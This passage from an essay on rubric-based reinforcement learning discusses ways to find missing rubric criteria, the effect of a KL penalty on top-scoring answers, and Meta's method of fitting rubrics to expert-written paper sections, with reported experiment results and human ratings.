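Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted win rate. Adding criteria during training raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2 to 3 points over the original model. A fixed list of general requirements did almost as well by this measure, so most of that gain may not depend on comparing answers.

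In a separate run on expert-written science rubrics, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 36.2% with the human-written criteria alone to at most 38.1% with the new criteria, a gain of about four questions out of 198.

This method mainly corrects failures that have already appeared. It can also reward a good feature that the rubric's author forgot, but only if a policy happens to produce it and o3-mini detects it. A developer without a stronger model would have to rely on a weaker one to find faults in the policy's answers, which is the problem rubrics were meant to solve.

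### Comparing excellent answers

Most pairs of answers from one policy differ in ordinary ways. Another proposal compares only excellent answers, because a rubric's mistakes are most harmful among the answers it scores highest. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that found rewards especially unreliable for such answers.

The mathematics of a KL penalty shows why the top of the scale matters so much. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the best possible policy gives an answer *y* the probability

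$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original policy and *r* is the reward. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.5 by *e*⁴, or about 55. A rubric that confuses poor answers with mediocre ones therefore has little effect on the final policy. One that can't tell a good answer from an excellent one gives the policy no reason to prefer the excellent one, and one that ranks them wrongly pushes it towards the worse.

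To refine a rubric this way, a developer collects strong answers to a question, perhaps from several models, and scores them with the current criteria. A capable model then compares the highest-scoring answers and describes what makes some better than others. The developer adds that difference to the rubric, rescores the answers, and repeats the process with the new highest-scoring answers.

When a model makes the comparisons, the new criteria contain only what that model can recognise. A weak grader could apply them afterwards, but it probably couldn't have found them. Experts could make the comparisons instead, which might draw out knowledge they had never stated. But the answers they compared would all come from existing models, so the criteria might not separate good answers from excellent ones once the policy surpassed those models.

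### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

Another way to find missing criteria is to use finished expert work. The Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) includes a method for improving a model's writing through reinforcement learning with rubrics aligned to human experts. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the experiments that Meta had described in a research blog a month earlier.

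The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the AI text to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With criteria that GPT-5.6 wrote for each task, the AI text scored higher every time. Those rubrics tended to reward breadth and penalise the human authors' deliberate omissions.

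So the judges already preferred AI text without the rubric, and the rubric made that preference stronger. This complicates the medical results, where researchers used judges without a rubric to show what the rubric had missed. *on slop 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports an even larger disagreement between a model judge and a human reader. Ranking texts blind, the author preferred human writing to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the model judge preferred the human writing in 5%. Reversing the judge's verdicts isn't a reliable fix, because the draft it ranks last out of many may just be bad.

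Meta's method adjusts the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics:

1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have models write alternatives.
2. A model writes rubrics from the current instructions, and a grader uses them to score both versions.
3. If the expert passages don't score higher, the researchers' system revises the instructions and tries again.
4. The policy trains on the resulting rubrics.
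5. The process starts again with the improved policy's writing, to find faults that the first rubrics missed.

A preliminary test used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which the researchers held back for validation. Over seven revisions of the instructions, the experts' average lead on the validation papers went from −4.2 points to +2.76. The revised instructions therefore worked on papers that weren't used to revise them. But any consistent difference between human and AI text would help a rubric separate the two, including stylistic habits unrelated to quality.

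The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the grader. GPT-5.6 graded the final tests with rubrics from Meta's method, on a scale where the human text scores 10. After two rounds, the best policy scored 9.60 on paper sections under the harshest of three such rubrics. Training raised the score on stories from 2.8 to 8.2.

Only 38 human ratings support these results. Eighteen came from the researchers, who judged sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. The other 20 came from readers of the stories, who preferred the trained model 19 times. Such lopsided results are very unlikely to be luck, so the training probably did improve the writing. But no rating compared the trained model with an expert, so the claim that it writes nearly as well as the experts rests on a model applying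 Meta's rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge may favour their own policy.

Of these repairs, this one is the most likely to capture expertise that nobody has stated. When an author leaves a minor result out of an introduction, comparing the original with a model's overfull version can reveal that judgement even if the author never explains it. But the comparison doesn't separate good judgement from personal habit. Experts could help by comparing the passages blind and discarding pairs in which they prefer the model's version.

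Even a rubric fitted to expert work needs a grader that can apply it. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the policy's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta attributes the poor result partly to the limits of the Qwen grader, although that grader was larger than the policy.
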